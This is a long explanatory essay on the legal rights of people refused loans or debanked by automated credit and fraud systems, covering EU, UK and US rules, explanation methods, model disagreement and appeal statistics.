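### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Firms may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

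A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the inputs and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, neither firm would have had to explain the refusal properly, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated a score.

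In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The credit agency therefore had to meet the requirements of Article 22 itself.

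The ruling leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the decision counts as solely automated. If a lender refuses everyone who scores below 500, the score clearly decides those cases. If staff review everyone between 500 and 600 and approve half of them, the score's role is less clear. A lender could also have a person approve whatever the software recommends, and then argue that the decision was no longer solely automated.

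In the second case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the judgment, saying that the company had already told CK enough, although the information it had given her suggested that her credit was very good.

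CK went back to court, and a court-appointed expert said she should receive the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores calculated by the same method over a year, so that she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court said that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be suitable.

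The Court's standard produces an explanation that most people could read, but the expert's list would have been better for catching a company that gave a false one. This concerned CK because the company's explanation seemed to contradict its own assessment. The Court partly dealt with the problem by holding that she could see the profile that had actually led to the refusal of her phone contract, and that the company had to explain any difference between that profile and the result it had given her. She waited more than five years for this ruling after winning in Austria.

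Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Austria could not deny access in every case where disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let firms rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The present wording applies unless the EU adopts the proposal, which is separate from the amendments to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026.

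The two rulings are not binding in Britain, which has loosened its own rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided that they tell those people and offer similar safeguards.

### The new European rules on consumer credit

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives borrowers more specific rights. It requires member states to let a consumer ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The passage reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer includes the right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and its logic. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review the assessment and its decision.

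The word "involves" means the right applies even if the software didn't decide alone, so a lender can't get around the right by having an employee approve each refusal.

The rules have applied since 20 November 2026, as Pitsilloudis (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency, but some people in the EU may not be able to use them yet. On 1 October the Commission gave Portugal and 15 other member states two months to put the directive into national law, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). A directive normally binds private lenders only through national law, so a borrower in a country that is late may have nothing to enforce against her bank.

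The directive would not help the upholsterer even in a country that met the deadline, because it protects consumers and she wants the loan to buy a sewing machine for her business. If she lived in the EU, she would have to rely on the GDPR, which protects individuals whatever the loan is for.

### Ninety days' notice when a British bank closes an account

British rules on account closures changed on 28 April 2026. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a bank to give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract, up from two months. In the notice, the bank must give its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The rules also cover payment and e-money firms, as DLA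 Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes, so they would help the upholsterer if her card payment processor dropped her.

Before the change, payment law did not require firms to give a reason for closing an account. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) found that customers were unlikely to understand why their provider was dropping them, and that two months was too short to find another. It estimated that the change would cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years. If banks kept closing accounts at the 2022 rate of about 343,000 a year, that would be about £22 per closure.

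The new rules apply only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. If the upholsterer opened her account in 2024, these regulations still entitle her to only two months' notice, without reasons. Her oldest and most important account may have the weakest protection. The rules also cover only terminations, so a bank that freezes her account for six weeks and then releases it does not have to send her a termination notice.

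The exceptions matter more for people wrongly suspected of crime. A bank need not give any termination notice if:

- it can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime
- it reasonably believes that the customer has probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services to others, and used the account in connection with that
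- immigration law requires it to close the account, or the government or the Financial Conduct Authority orders it to end the contract.

For some other closures, the bank must give notice without delay but does not have to give it 90 days in advance. These include cases where the customer abused staff in a way that amounts to an offence, or gave false information without which the bank would not have accepted her. Any conflicting legal duty also overrides the rules.

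An earlier draft would have required a bank to believe that a serious crime was involved. After comments from financial firms and their trade associations, the Treasury lowered this to "reasonable grounds to suspect", accepting that belief would be too hard a standard to meet alongside other financial crime laws. English courts have described suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that something is true. A type of alert that is right only 8% of the time might meet that description, although a bank would still need reasonable grounds and a court might want more than a model's score.

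The reform therefore helps a customer whose bank finds her unprofitable or dislikes her opinions, but it does much less for someone whose cash deposits a model has flagged as money laundering.

### How newer AI laws exempt fraud checks

Colorado made a similar choice in *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, which covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about financial and lending services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A firm must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the firm must describe the decision and the system's part in it, and explain how to find out what kinds of personal data were used and where they came from.

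The person may also correct inaccurate data and have the decision reconsidered, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a human with authority to overrule the system. She can't demand that the score itself be corrected. A lender that sends an ECOA notice doesn't have to send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

But the law's definition of an important decision excludes activities relating to technology used for money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention, including identity verification. The scope of this exclusion is open to dispute. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) interprets it as covering these tools only when they perform compliance functions, not when they make the kind of decision the law regulates. On that reading, a bank might have to explain an account closure that resulted from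 a fraud score.

The text seems to support a broader reading of the exclusion. A 2024 amendment to Colorado's earlier AI bill exempted anti-fraud technology unless it made an important decision or was a substantial factor in one. The 2026 law's fraud exclusion has no such condition. However, the exclusion ends with the phrase "required under state or federal law", which a court could read as limiting the exemption to controls that a law requires. Even under that reading, another section lets firms withhold any information that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of a legally required anti-fraud or anti-money-laundering programme.

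People can't sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 firms will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Enforcement could also start late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the AI company x.AI challenged the earlier law in federal court, and the court has ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law or its replacement until after a ruling on x.AI's request for an injunction.

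California's privacy regulator has adopted its own rules for automated decisions, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027 for firms already using such systems. People get advance notice, can ask how the system reached its decision, and can opt out unless the firm offers an appeal to a human. The rules let firms withhold details that would weaken their defences against fraud, a narrower exception than exempting fraud tools. But California's privacy law doesn't apply to personal data covered by the federal law on consumers' financial privacy, so it does little for ordinary household bank customers.

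The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excludes those used to detect financial fraud. It also excludes biometric systems meant only to confirm that people are who they say they are, such as software that compares a selfie with a passport. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements for credit models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Banks retrain their models from time to time, so whether the requirements apply to existing models may depend on whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

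The table compares what each law offers someone refused a loan with what it offers someone whose bank closes her account after a fraud alert.

| Law | Refused loan | Account closed after a fraud alert |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Specific reasons | No reasons |
| GDPR | Explanation and human review, if software or a score effectively decided | The same in principle, with limits where other laws require secrecy |
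| EU consumer credit directive | Explanation, a chance to reply and a review | Not covered |
| UK closure rules | Not covered | 90 days' notice and reasons, unless an exception applies |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, data used and human review | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the system | No high-risk requirements |

The GDPR is the exception in the last column. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which national law may let software make decisions alone. In the SCHUFA case, the Court said that any law authorising such decisions must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. These safeguards therefore apply even when the purpose is to prevent fraud.

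### The argument for secrecy

Banks have a serious argument for saying little when they suspect a crime. It can be set out as follows:

1. The reason for a freeze or closure reveals something about what the bank can detect.
2. Criminals will use this knowledge to avoid detection, and more people will lose money.
3. The bank can't give the reason only to honest customers, because it doesn't yet know who they are.
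4. The law forbids the bank to reveal that it has made a suspicious activity report.
5. The bank should therefore give no reason when it suspects fraud or money laundering.

Some reasons reveal more about a bank's methods than others. Telling the upholsterer that her payment scored 910 because her phone was new, and that 890 would have passed, would help a thief a great deal. Telling her that the bank confused her with a woman of the same name in a news story would reveal almost nothing. Failed identity checks are a harder case, because thieves could use the reason to correct stolen data.

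Criminals can also learn without explanations, because they see which payments go through, and a gang with many accounts can experiment. Suppose one of a payment's ten features caused a block, and a fraudster changes one feature at a time until a payment succeeds. He would need five or six attempts on average, or one if he had a precise explanation. Secrecy therefore slows him down and may make him lose several accounts. The upholsterer has only one account and doesn't want to experiment with it, so secrecy harms her much more.

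In the earlier example of a bank screening a million payments, the model caught 900 frauds and flagged 9,990 honest payments. Suppose explaining every block helps criminals avoid detection, so the model catches only 850 frauds. At £500 each, the extra 50 frauds cost £25,000. The explanations are still worth giving if they save each wrongly flagged customer more than about £2.50, perhaps by sparing her a phone call. If the number caught fell to 700, they would have to save her about £10.

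These numbers are invented, and banks rarely publish data on how much criminals learn from explanations. A bank might reasonably keep its explanation of a declined payment short. But explaining a closed account might save an honest customer hundreds of pounds, so silence would be the better policy only if criminals learned far more from the explanation.

If more than nine in ten flags are wrong, a policy of silence mostly affects honest customers, even though the bank can't tell in advance which customers are honest and which are criminals.

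### What the law on suspicious activity reports forbids

The law does require some secrecy, but less than banks sometimes assume. In the United States, a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her, or disclose information that would reveal that a report exists. The rules distinguish the report from the facts and transactions behind it, which can exist in the bank's ordinary records whether or not anyone filed a report. In Britain, bank staff commit an offence if they disclose that someone has made a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation.

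Neither rule forbids a bank from asking the upholsterer where her cash came from. Banks ask such questions routinely, even when they have made no report. A bank needs to be careful if its explanation would make sense only to someone who knew about a report, or if it is waiting for the authorities' permission to release money, because then it can't tell her what it is waiting for.

A bank can also reveal that it has reported a customer by giving her no explanation. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts and has reported 300 of the customers. If it explains only the other 700 closures, every customer who hears nothing can work out that the bank reported her. If it sends all 1,000 a brief notice that looks the same whether or not there was a report, a customer who knows these figures can infer only a 30% chance that she was reported.

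Britain's new rules may let customers infer a bank's suspicions from its silence. A customer with a new account who gets no notice can read the list of exceptions and guess that the bank suspects her of a crime. She can't be certain, because the bank may instead have failed to complete a routine check, but a criminal can make the same guess. The exceptions remove the bank's duty to send a notice but don't forbid it from sending one, so it could still send a short, standard message wherever the law allows.

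### What a bank can safely disclose

A New Zealand case shows how much a bank can fail to tell a customer even when it has no reason for secrecy. Isabel had been buying cryptocurrency through her account since October 2023. In July 2025 a $1,000 purchase set off her bank's fraud detection. The bank blocked her card and online banking and texted to ask her to confirm the payment. She replied promptly, spoke to someone the next morning and got her access back.

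On 9 August a $2,000 purchase triggered another block. Isabel confirmed the payment by phone, and the bank told her it would restore her access. Later that day it blocked her again and emailed her that it had begun an investigation. She asked why, and how she could get at her money. She heard nothing until 14 August, after she had complained.

In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026), the ombudsman accepted that the bank was right to ask a customer, Isabel, about the purchases but criticised how it communicated with her. The bank's employee didn't clearly explain that it feared a scam until late in a phone call of almost 30 minutes. The bank's email did not explain what the restrictions meant or how Isabel could access her money, and was vague about when the investigation would end. In a later call, the bank did not answer her questions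 about her scheduled payments. It eventually paid her $500 and agreed to train staff and rewrite its emails.

The argument for secrecy is very weak here because the bank thought Isabel might be the victim. If a scammer was deceiving her, a clear explanation was the best protection the bank could offer. Telling her how she could pay for food during the investigation would not have given a criminal any useful information.

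A bank can therefore decide separately how much to disclose about each part of a case:

- **What happens now.** The bank can almost always say what it has blocked, whether wages and bills will go through, whom to contact and when it will next review the case.
- **The category of concern.** "We need to understand your cash deposits" tells the upholsterer to look for her receipts. It doesn't say how large or frequent the deposits were before the bank noticed them.
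- **The data used.** Naming a credit bureau, a shared fraud list or a news article lets her check for a mistake. The bank may need to withhold a source if naming it would expose an informant or an investigation.
- **The detection method.** Banks have the strongest case for keeping the exact threshold, the weight of each input and the pattern that set off an alert secret.

A vague category can be nearly useless. Bank of America gave "suspicious activity" as its explanation for rejecting thousands of theft claims, but the phrase covers everything from a stolen card to terrorism. A regulator could write a standard set of perhaps ten or twenty categories, each specific enough to tell an honest customer what evidence to send. Criminals would learn little from a list that every bank used.

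If even the category is too sensitive to disclose, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence on her behalf. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already requires something like this for trade secrets. A reviewer with security clearance could check whether a bank had reasonable grounds for closing an account without telling the customer what they were. In the United States, the reviewer could examine the underlying transactions, but a private reviewer would probably need new legal permission to see the suspicious activity report itself.

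This kind of review works best for mistakes that are visible in the bank's own file, such as a report about someone with a different date of birth. It works less well when only the customer knows the innocent explanation. A reviewer who doesn't know that the upholsterer sells restored chairs for cash at a monthly market may agree that her deposits look strange, so somebody still has to ask her about them.

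## What it takes to contest a decision

A lender refuses the upholsterer a £3,000 loan because she has "too much debt for her income". She could accept that the refusal was right, earn more, pay off some debt and reapply. Or she could check the debts in her file, find another woman's phone contract among them and contest the refusal on the grounds that the debt isn't hers.

Recourse is advice on what to change before reapplying. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and it may help with either, both or neither. Even good recourse advice can be harmful if the decision was a mistake, since an applicant might pay off a stranger's phone bill that was listed in their file by error.

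### Three ways to explain a model's decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with £400 less debt, you would have been approved". Software can find one without looking inside the model, by trying altered versions of the application and picking the approved version closest to the original. But many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, and which is closest depends on how the software compares £400 of debt with, say, an extra year in business.

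LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how each feature affects the model's score for people like the applicant. It generates many hypothetical applicants who resemble her, records the model's score for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A negative weight on debt in this formula means that more debt tends to lower the score for applicants like her.

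An anchor is a short rule that almost guarantees a decision. For the upholsterer, the rule might be "in business for less than two years and no savings". If the model refuses 98% of invented applicants who resemble her and meet both conditions, those conditions are enough to explain the refusal, and small differences in income hardly matter.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a mistake

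People often judge these explanations by common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers and found that it refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The explanation method LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make anyone a better risk, so the model has gone wrong.

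The refusal may still have been right. The two requests are so similar that they should get the same answer, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The applicant has found an error somewhere near her case, and most models make some errors.

A suspicious LIME weight is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. An applicant's true chance is 60%, but the model estimates 80%, and its estimate wrongly falls as income rises. The estimate and the weight on income are both wrong, but the decision to approve is right.

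Anchors have a similar limitation. Suppose loan officers know that people with large savings nearly always repay, but the anchor shows that the model refuses many of them. If the upholsterer has large savings, what the officers know is already a good argument against her refusal, even without the anchor. If she only resembles people with large savings, the anchor shows that the model misjudges many of them, but not whether it misjudged her.

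Freiesleben and colleagues rank challenges by how directly they bear on the person's own decision, with the strongest first:

| Level | What the refused applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts the model overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | Her real features justify approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
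| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with sound common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | LIME weights that conflict with sound common sense |

They argue that only the top two levels can justify reversing a decision. Even overlooked facts rarely prove that an applicant would have repaid, because nobody can observe repayment in advance, but they are usually the closest she can get to proof.

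### Wrong data and overlooked facts

The upholsterer can contest the decision most simply by showing that the data was wrong, because removing the other woman's debt would lift her own estimate above the lender's threshold. The phone company can confirm that the debt isn't hers, but only the lender can rerun the model without it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data used about them and to have "what-if access", which lets them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. A lender that still trusts its model could hardly dismiss the model's new estimate.

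Overlooked facts, such as the upholsterer's signed hotel orders, are harder to assess. Her lender should consider them, because judgments should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information would not cause an ideal lender to make more mistakes on average. But a real lender has no model that includes hotel orders, so somebody has to judge how much they matter. Applicants also choose which facts to send, so the lender might reasonably ask whether she has lost any other large customers.

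### When equally good models disagree

Equally accurate models can produce different results for the same person because developers make many choices in training them, some arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a group of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

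Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate. The upholsterer's data is correct, but 62 models refuse her and 38 approve her. The lender happens to be using one of the 62. If her features justify a refusal, 38 models are wrong about her. If they justify approval, 62 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 38% chance of misjudging her. In general,

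chance of misjudging her ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse).

This figure measures how unreliable the lender's method is for her, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If people with her features repay only 85% of the time, the refusal was correct even though 38 models gave a different answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that predictive multiplicity concerns whether an equally valid model could have given a different answer, which is separate from whether the answer was correct. Even if all 100 models gave the same answer, they could all be wrong.

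The upholsterer has shown that the lender had no good reason to prefer a model that refused her. That seems enough for her to demand another review of her application, though probably not the loan itself.

The size of the disagreement also matters. If all 100 estimates fall between 88% and 92%, she is a borderline applicant. With £300 of interest to gain and £2,700 to lose, lending to someone with an 89% chance of repaying costs the lender £30 on average, so giving her the benefit of the doubt is cheap. If the estimates range from 60% to 98%, the models give little indication of how likely she is to repay. Lending to her would cost £900 on average if the lowest estimate is right, so the lender should find out more before deciding.

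One objection is that models disagree too often for disagreement to be a workable ground of appeal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) found that between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset, got conflicting predictions from models within 1% of the best one. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at about 52% for American data on reoffending. But that test covered more than 2 million models and counted a conflict if even one gave a different prediction.

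It makes more sense to count how many models disagree with the majority. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a "conflict ratio", the share of models in the minority, which runs from 0 to 0.5. The upholsterer's ratio is 0.38. They recommend that people help decide cases with a high ratio, but they don't call for automatic reversal. A regulator could require a review when the ratio is above, say, 0.2, which would exclude cases where only a few models disagree.

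Serious disagreement between similarly accurate models may also be less common than the early results suggested. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 such models to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

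Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the result of whichever model rates them lowest risk, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with their ordinary models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the trade-off with the legal principle that doubts should favour the accused. That principle fits a fraud listing better than a loan refusal, because a lender that refuses a loan isn't accusing the applicant of anything.

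A firm could also hide disagreement by training 100 nearly identical models. Frohnapfel and colleagues found far less disagreement among models trained on the same data than among models each trained on a different random sample. In one experiment with artificial data, 200 models trained this second way worked nearly as well as 10,000. Any rule based on disagreement would therefore have to specify how firms build the comparison models.

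*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adjusts models' predictions where they conflict, using data kept back from training. This could improve decisions, but a lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so the adjustments would be least reliable for the kinds of applicants it usually refuses.

### When a counterfactual can be enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" includes being reviewed or rerun. They distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and require only the former. The German applicant's odd result might meet that standard, even though Freiesleben and colleagues are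 right that it doesn't justify a reversal.

The two papers differ more over discrimination. Suppose the upholsterer learns that the lender would have approved her if she were a man. Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual can be sufficient grounds for a challenge, whether or not the refusal matched her odds of repaying, because her sex should not have affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections like this aside.

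Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A lender could truthfully tell a woman it rejected that she would have been approved with £4,000 more income, and never mention her sex. Huang and Grote expect this problem because a challenge, unlike recourse, sets the person against the firm. Even an honest firm would have a lot to check, since a model might favour white men without favouring all white people or all men. With five forbidden characteristics, the firm would have 31 combinations to test. If the model doesn't receive a characteristic directly, someone would have to vary a stand-in for it, as the 2026 mortgage audit did with neighbourhoods.

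Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong data. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She would discover the error only if the explanation happened to mention a required ratio that she already met. Showing her the record would be much simpler.

They also consider people whom a generally accurate model misjudges. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Learning that his diet caused the prediction would let him explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

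Huang and Grote's solution is to let people choose several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field.

### Five points at which a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five things that a person needs in order to challenge a decision. Suppose the upholsterer's bank freezes her account. Her challenge could fail because she lacks any one of them:

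1. Reasons: the bank tells her only that it is reviewing her account.
2. Evidence: it mentions her cash deposits, but she can't see its records or test its conclusion.
3. A forum: she has receipts, but nobody at the bank will look at them.
4. Standards: a reviewer looks at them, but no rule determines what would be enough to clear her.
5. A remedy: the reviewer agrees with her, but the account stays frozen.

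Stewart argues that law and research have concentrated on giving people reasons and neglected evidence. His proposal, "counterfactual interrogation", resembles Huang and Grote's but is more detailed about procedure. A person could request access to a test version of the system within 30 days of a decision. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her data and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. The firm would have to keep the version that made the decision. If it didn't, the presumption would favour her.

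In his example, an automated hiring system scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. This suggests that the system penalises her age, and the employer should have to explain why, whichever score is right. It doesn't prove that she deserved an interview, because the 0.71 could be the mistaken score, just as the approval at 1,382 could have been the mistake in the German case.

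Stewart would therefore treat such a result as grounds for an appeal, not for automatic reversal. A person could appeal if a change carried her across the threshold, moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or moved her by more than 5 points when she was already close to the threshold. She could also appeal if three or more changes together fit a known pattern of discrimination. He presents these numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust.

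### Testing a frozen account

Fraudsters could use the same tests to learn how to avoid detection. Someone looking for the largest payment under £1,000 that a bank would allow could start at £500, halve the remaining range with each query, and find the answer to the nearest pound in about ten queries. At 50 queries per account, a gang with 20 frozen accounts would have 1,000. Stewart replies that 50 queries can't reveal how a complex model works as a whole. That is probably true, but a fraudster only needs to find one payment that the bank would allow.

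Stewart accepts that people shouldn't have direct access to fraud models. Instead, a licensed representative would run the tests on the customer's behalf, possibly after a delay, and tell her only what she needs for her appeal. The representative could lose their licence for misusing this access.

Suppose the upholsterer's bank scores accounts from 0 to 1,000 and freezes those above 900. Her representative runs these tests, changing one thing at a time:

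| Change to her record | Score | Would the bank freeze the account? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 930 | Yes |
| Remove a news story about another woman with her name | 925 | Yes |
| Pay in the same monthly cash total in weekly amounts | 780 | No |
| Correct her trade from "money transfer" to "furniture repair" | 640 | No |

The trade code caused the freeze, and she can prove the code is wrong with her invoices and tax records. This is the strongest kind of challenge, because the bank's own model would not have frozen her account with the correct code. The bank should also delete the news story, though it didn't cause the freeze.

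The result for weekly deposits is harder to use. It may show that the model is too sensitive to timing, but it doesn't show which score is right. It would also help a money launderer, so the representative can report it to the bank or a regulator and tell the upholsterer only about the trade code.

Delay is a serious weakness of this arrangement. Stewart suggests that fraud alerts could be opened to testing after they clear, which would be too late for someone whose rent is due. The bank should check her trade and receipts straight away, release any money that isn't in dispute, and leave the full test for cases that remain unresolved.

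Testing also works less well if an investigator made the final decision, since nobody can rerun the investigator's judgment with different inputs. Stewart would still make the bank explain a large change in the score. If the investigator relied on the score, the bank has to justify the score's sensitivity. Otherwise, it should explain why it uses the model at all.

A firm might cheat by making its system behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart recommends unannounced regulatory checks, along with records that show whether the firm processes test cases differently from real ones.

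### Who has the time and skill to run the tests?

Fifty queries are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The upholsterer may never have heard of a trade code, and even if she has, she might use her queries to ask about her age and address. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows her own habits better than anyone but can't tell which matter. A case worker who had seen many frozen accounts would probably check the trade code early.

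Stewart would have the system run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests whenever someone asked, and report the results in plain language. Publicly funded services would help with harder cases. He expects few people to use the system, because Americans file only about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, equal to about 4% of consumers who use credit. A rate that low suggests that firms could afford the testing, but it may also mean that many people with errors in their files never complain.

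Some checks don't require the customer to start them. Before refusing a loan, a lender could show the applicant her data and ask her to confirm it, then run her application through its alternative models and send her to a member of staff if the results differed. This would also help people who assume the computer must be right.

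## Whether appeals and human review correct errors

Suppose banks close 10,000 accounts in a year. Two hundred customers appeal, and the banks reverse 50 of the closures. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is 25%. Even if all 50 reversals were right, the share of all 10,000 closures that were mistakes could be much lower or higher than 25%.

| | If 1,000 closures were wrongful | If 200 closures were wrongful |
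|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closures reversed | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongful closures left in place | 950 | 150 |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 5% | 25% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 25% |

Let *W* be the number of wrongful closures, *a* the share of wronged customers who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. The number of mistakes left in place is

*W* × (1 − *as*).

If 1,000 customers are wrongly excluded, 10% of them appeal and half of those appeals succeed, appeals correct 50 mistakes. A perfect reviewer would correct 100. If half of the wronged customers appealed and the success rate stayed the same, appeals would correct 250. When few people appeal, making it easier to do so can therefore help more than improving the reviewers.

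People who appeal may also differ from those who don't. Mistakes will be less common among unappealed closures than among appealed ones if customers with the best evidence are the most likely to appeal, but more common if those customers open an account elsewhere instead. The overturn rate also doesn't reflect delay, since a reversal after six months counts the same as one the next day.

A bank could estimate how many of the closures that nobody appealed were wrong by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of them. If it checked 500 of the 9,800 and found 40 mistakes, it could estimate that 8% were wrong, or between roughly 550 and 1,020 closures after allowing for sampling error. Reading the files alone wouldn't catch mistakes that only the customer could explain, so reviewers would also have to contact customers.

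### Complaints to Britain's ombudsman

British customers complain first to their bank. If they are unhappy with its answer, or hear nothing for eight weeks, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. In 2022–23 the service received at least 1,389 complaints about closed current accounts and upheld 25% of them, according to Lipson. That is about 350 upheld complaints, or roughly one for every 1,000 accounts that British banks closed in 2022. Either banks are nearly always right or very few wronged customers reach the ombudsman, but we can't tell which from these figures.

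Lipson found that customers whose complaints the ombudsman upholds very rarely get their accounts back, and typically receive compensation and an apology instead. The uphold rate therefore overstates how often customers regain their accounts.

Complaints about account closures later rose from about 2,700 in one year to almost 3,900 the next, apparently 2023–24, according to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. The ombudsman sided with customers in 36% of rulings, up from less than 30% in each of the previous three years. The complaint totals include businesses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1,389. Banks may have been making more mistakes, or publicity about Nigel Farage's account may have encouraged people with good cases to complain.

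Even the higher total of 3,900 complaints is small compared with the number of closures. A critic quoted in GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* put the number of closures at 317,000 for 2024, 408,000 for 2025 and 453,000 most recently. If those figures are about right, the complaints equal roughly 1% of a year's closures. UK Finance replied that banks close accounts only after extensive review, but a low complaint rate doesn't confirm that.

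More recent official figures cover complaints of every kind. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Complaints about car finance agreements fell from 76,200 to 37,700 over the same period, so the mix of cases changed a great deal. Current accounts were the largest category in the first three months of 2026, with 8,600 of 53,000 new complaints, the service reported, but that category includes disputes about scams and poor service as well as closures.

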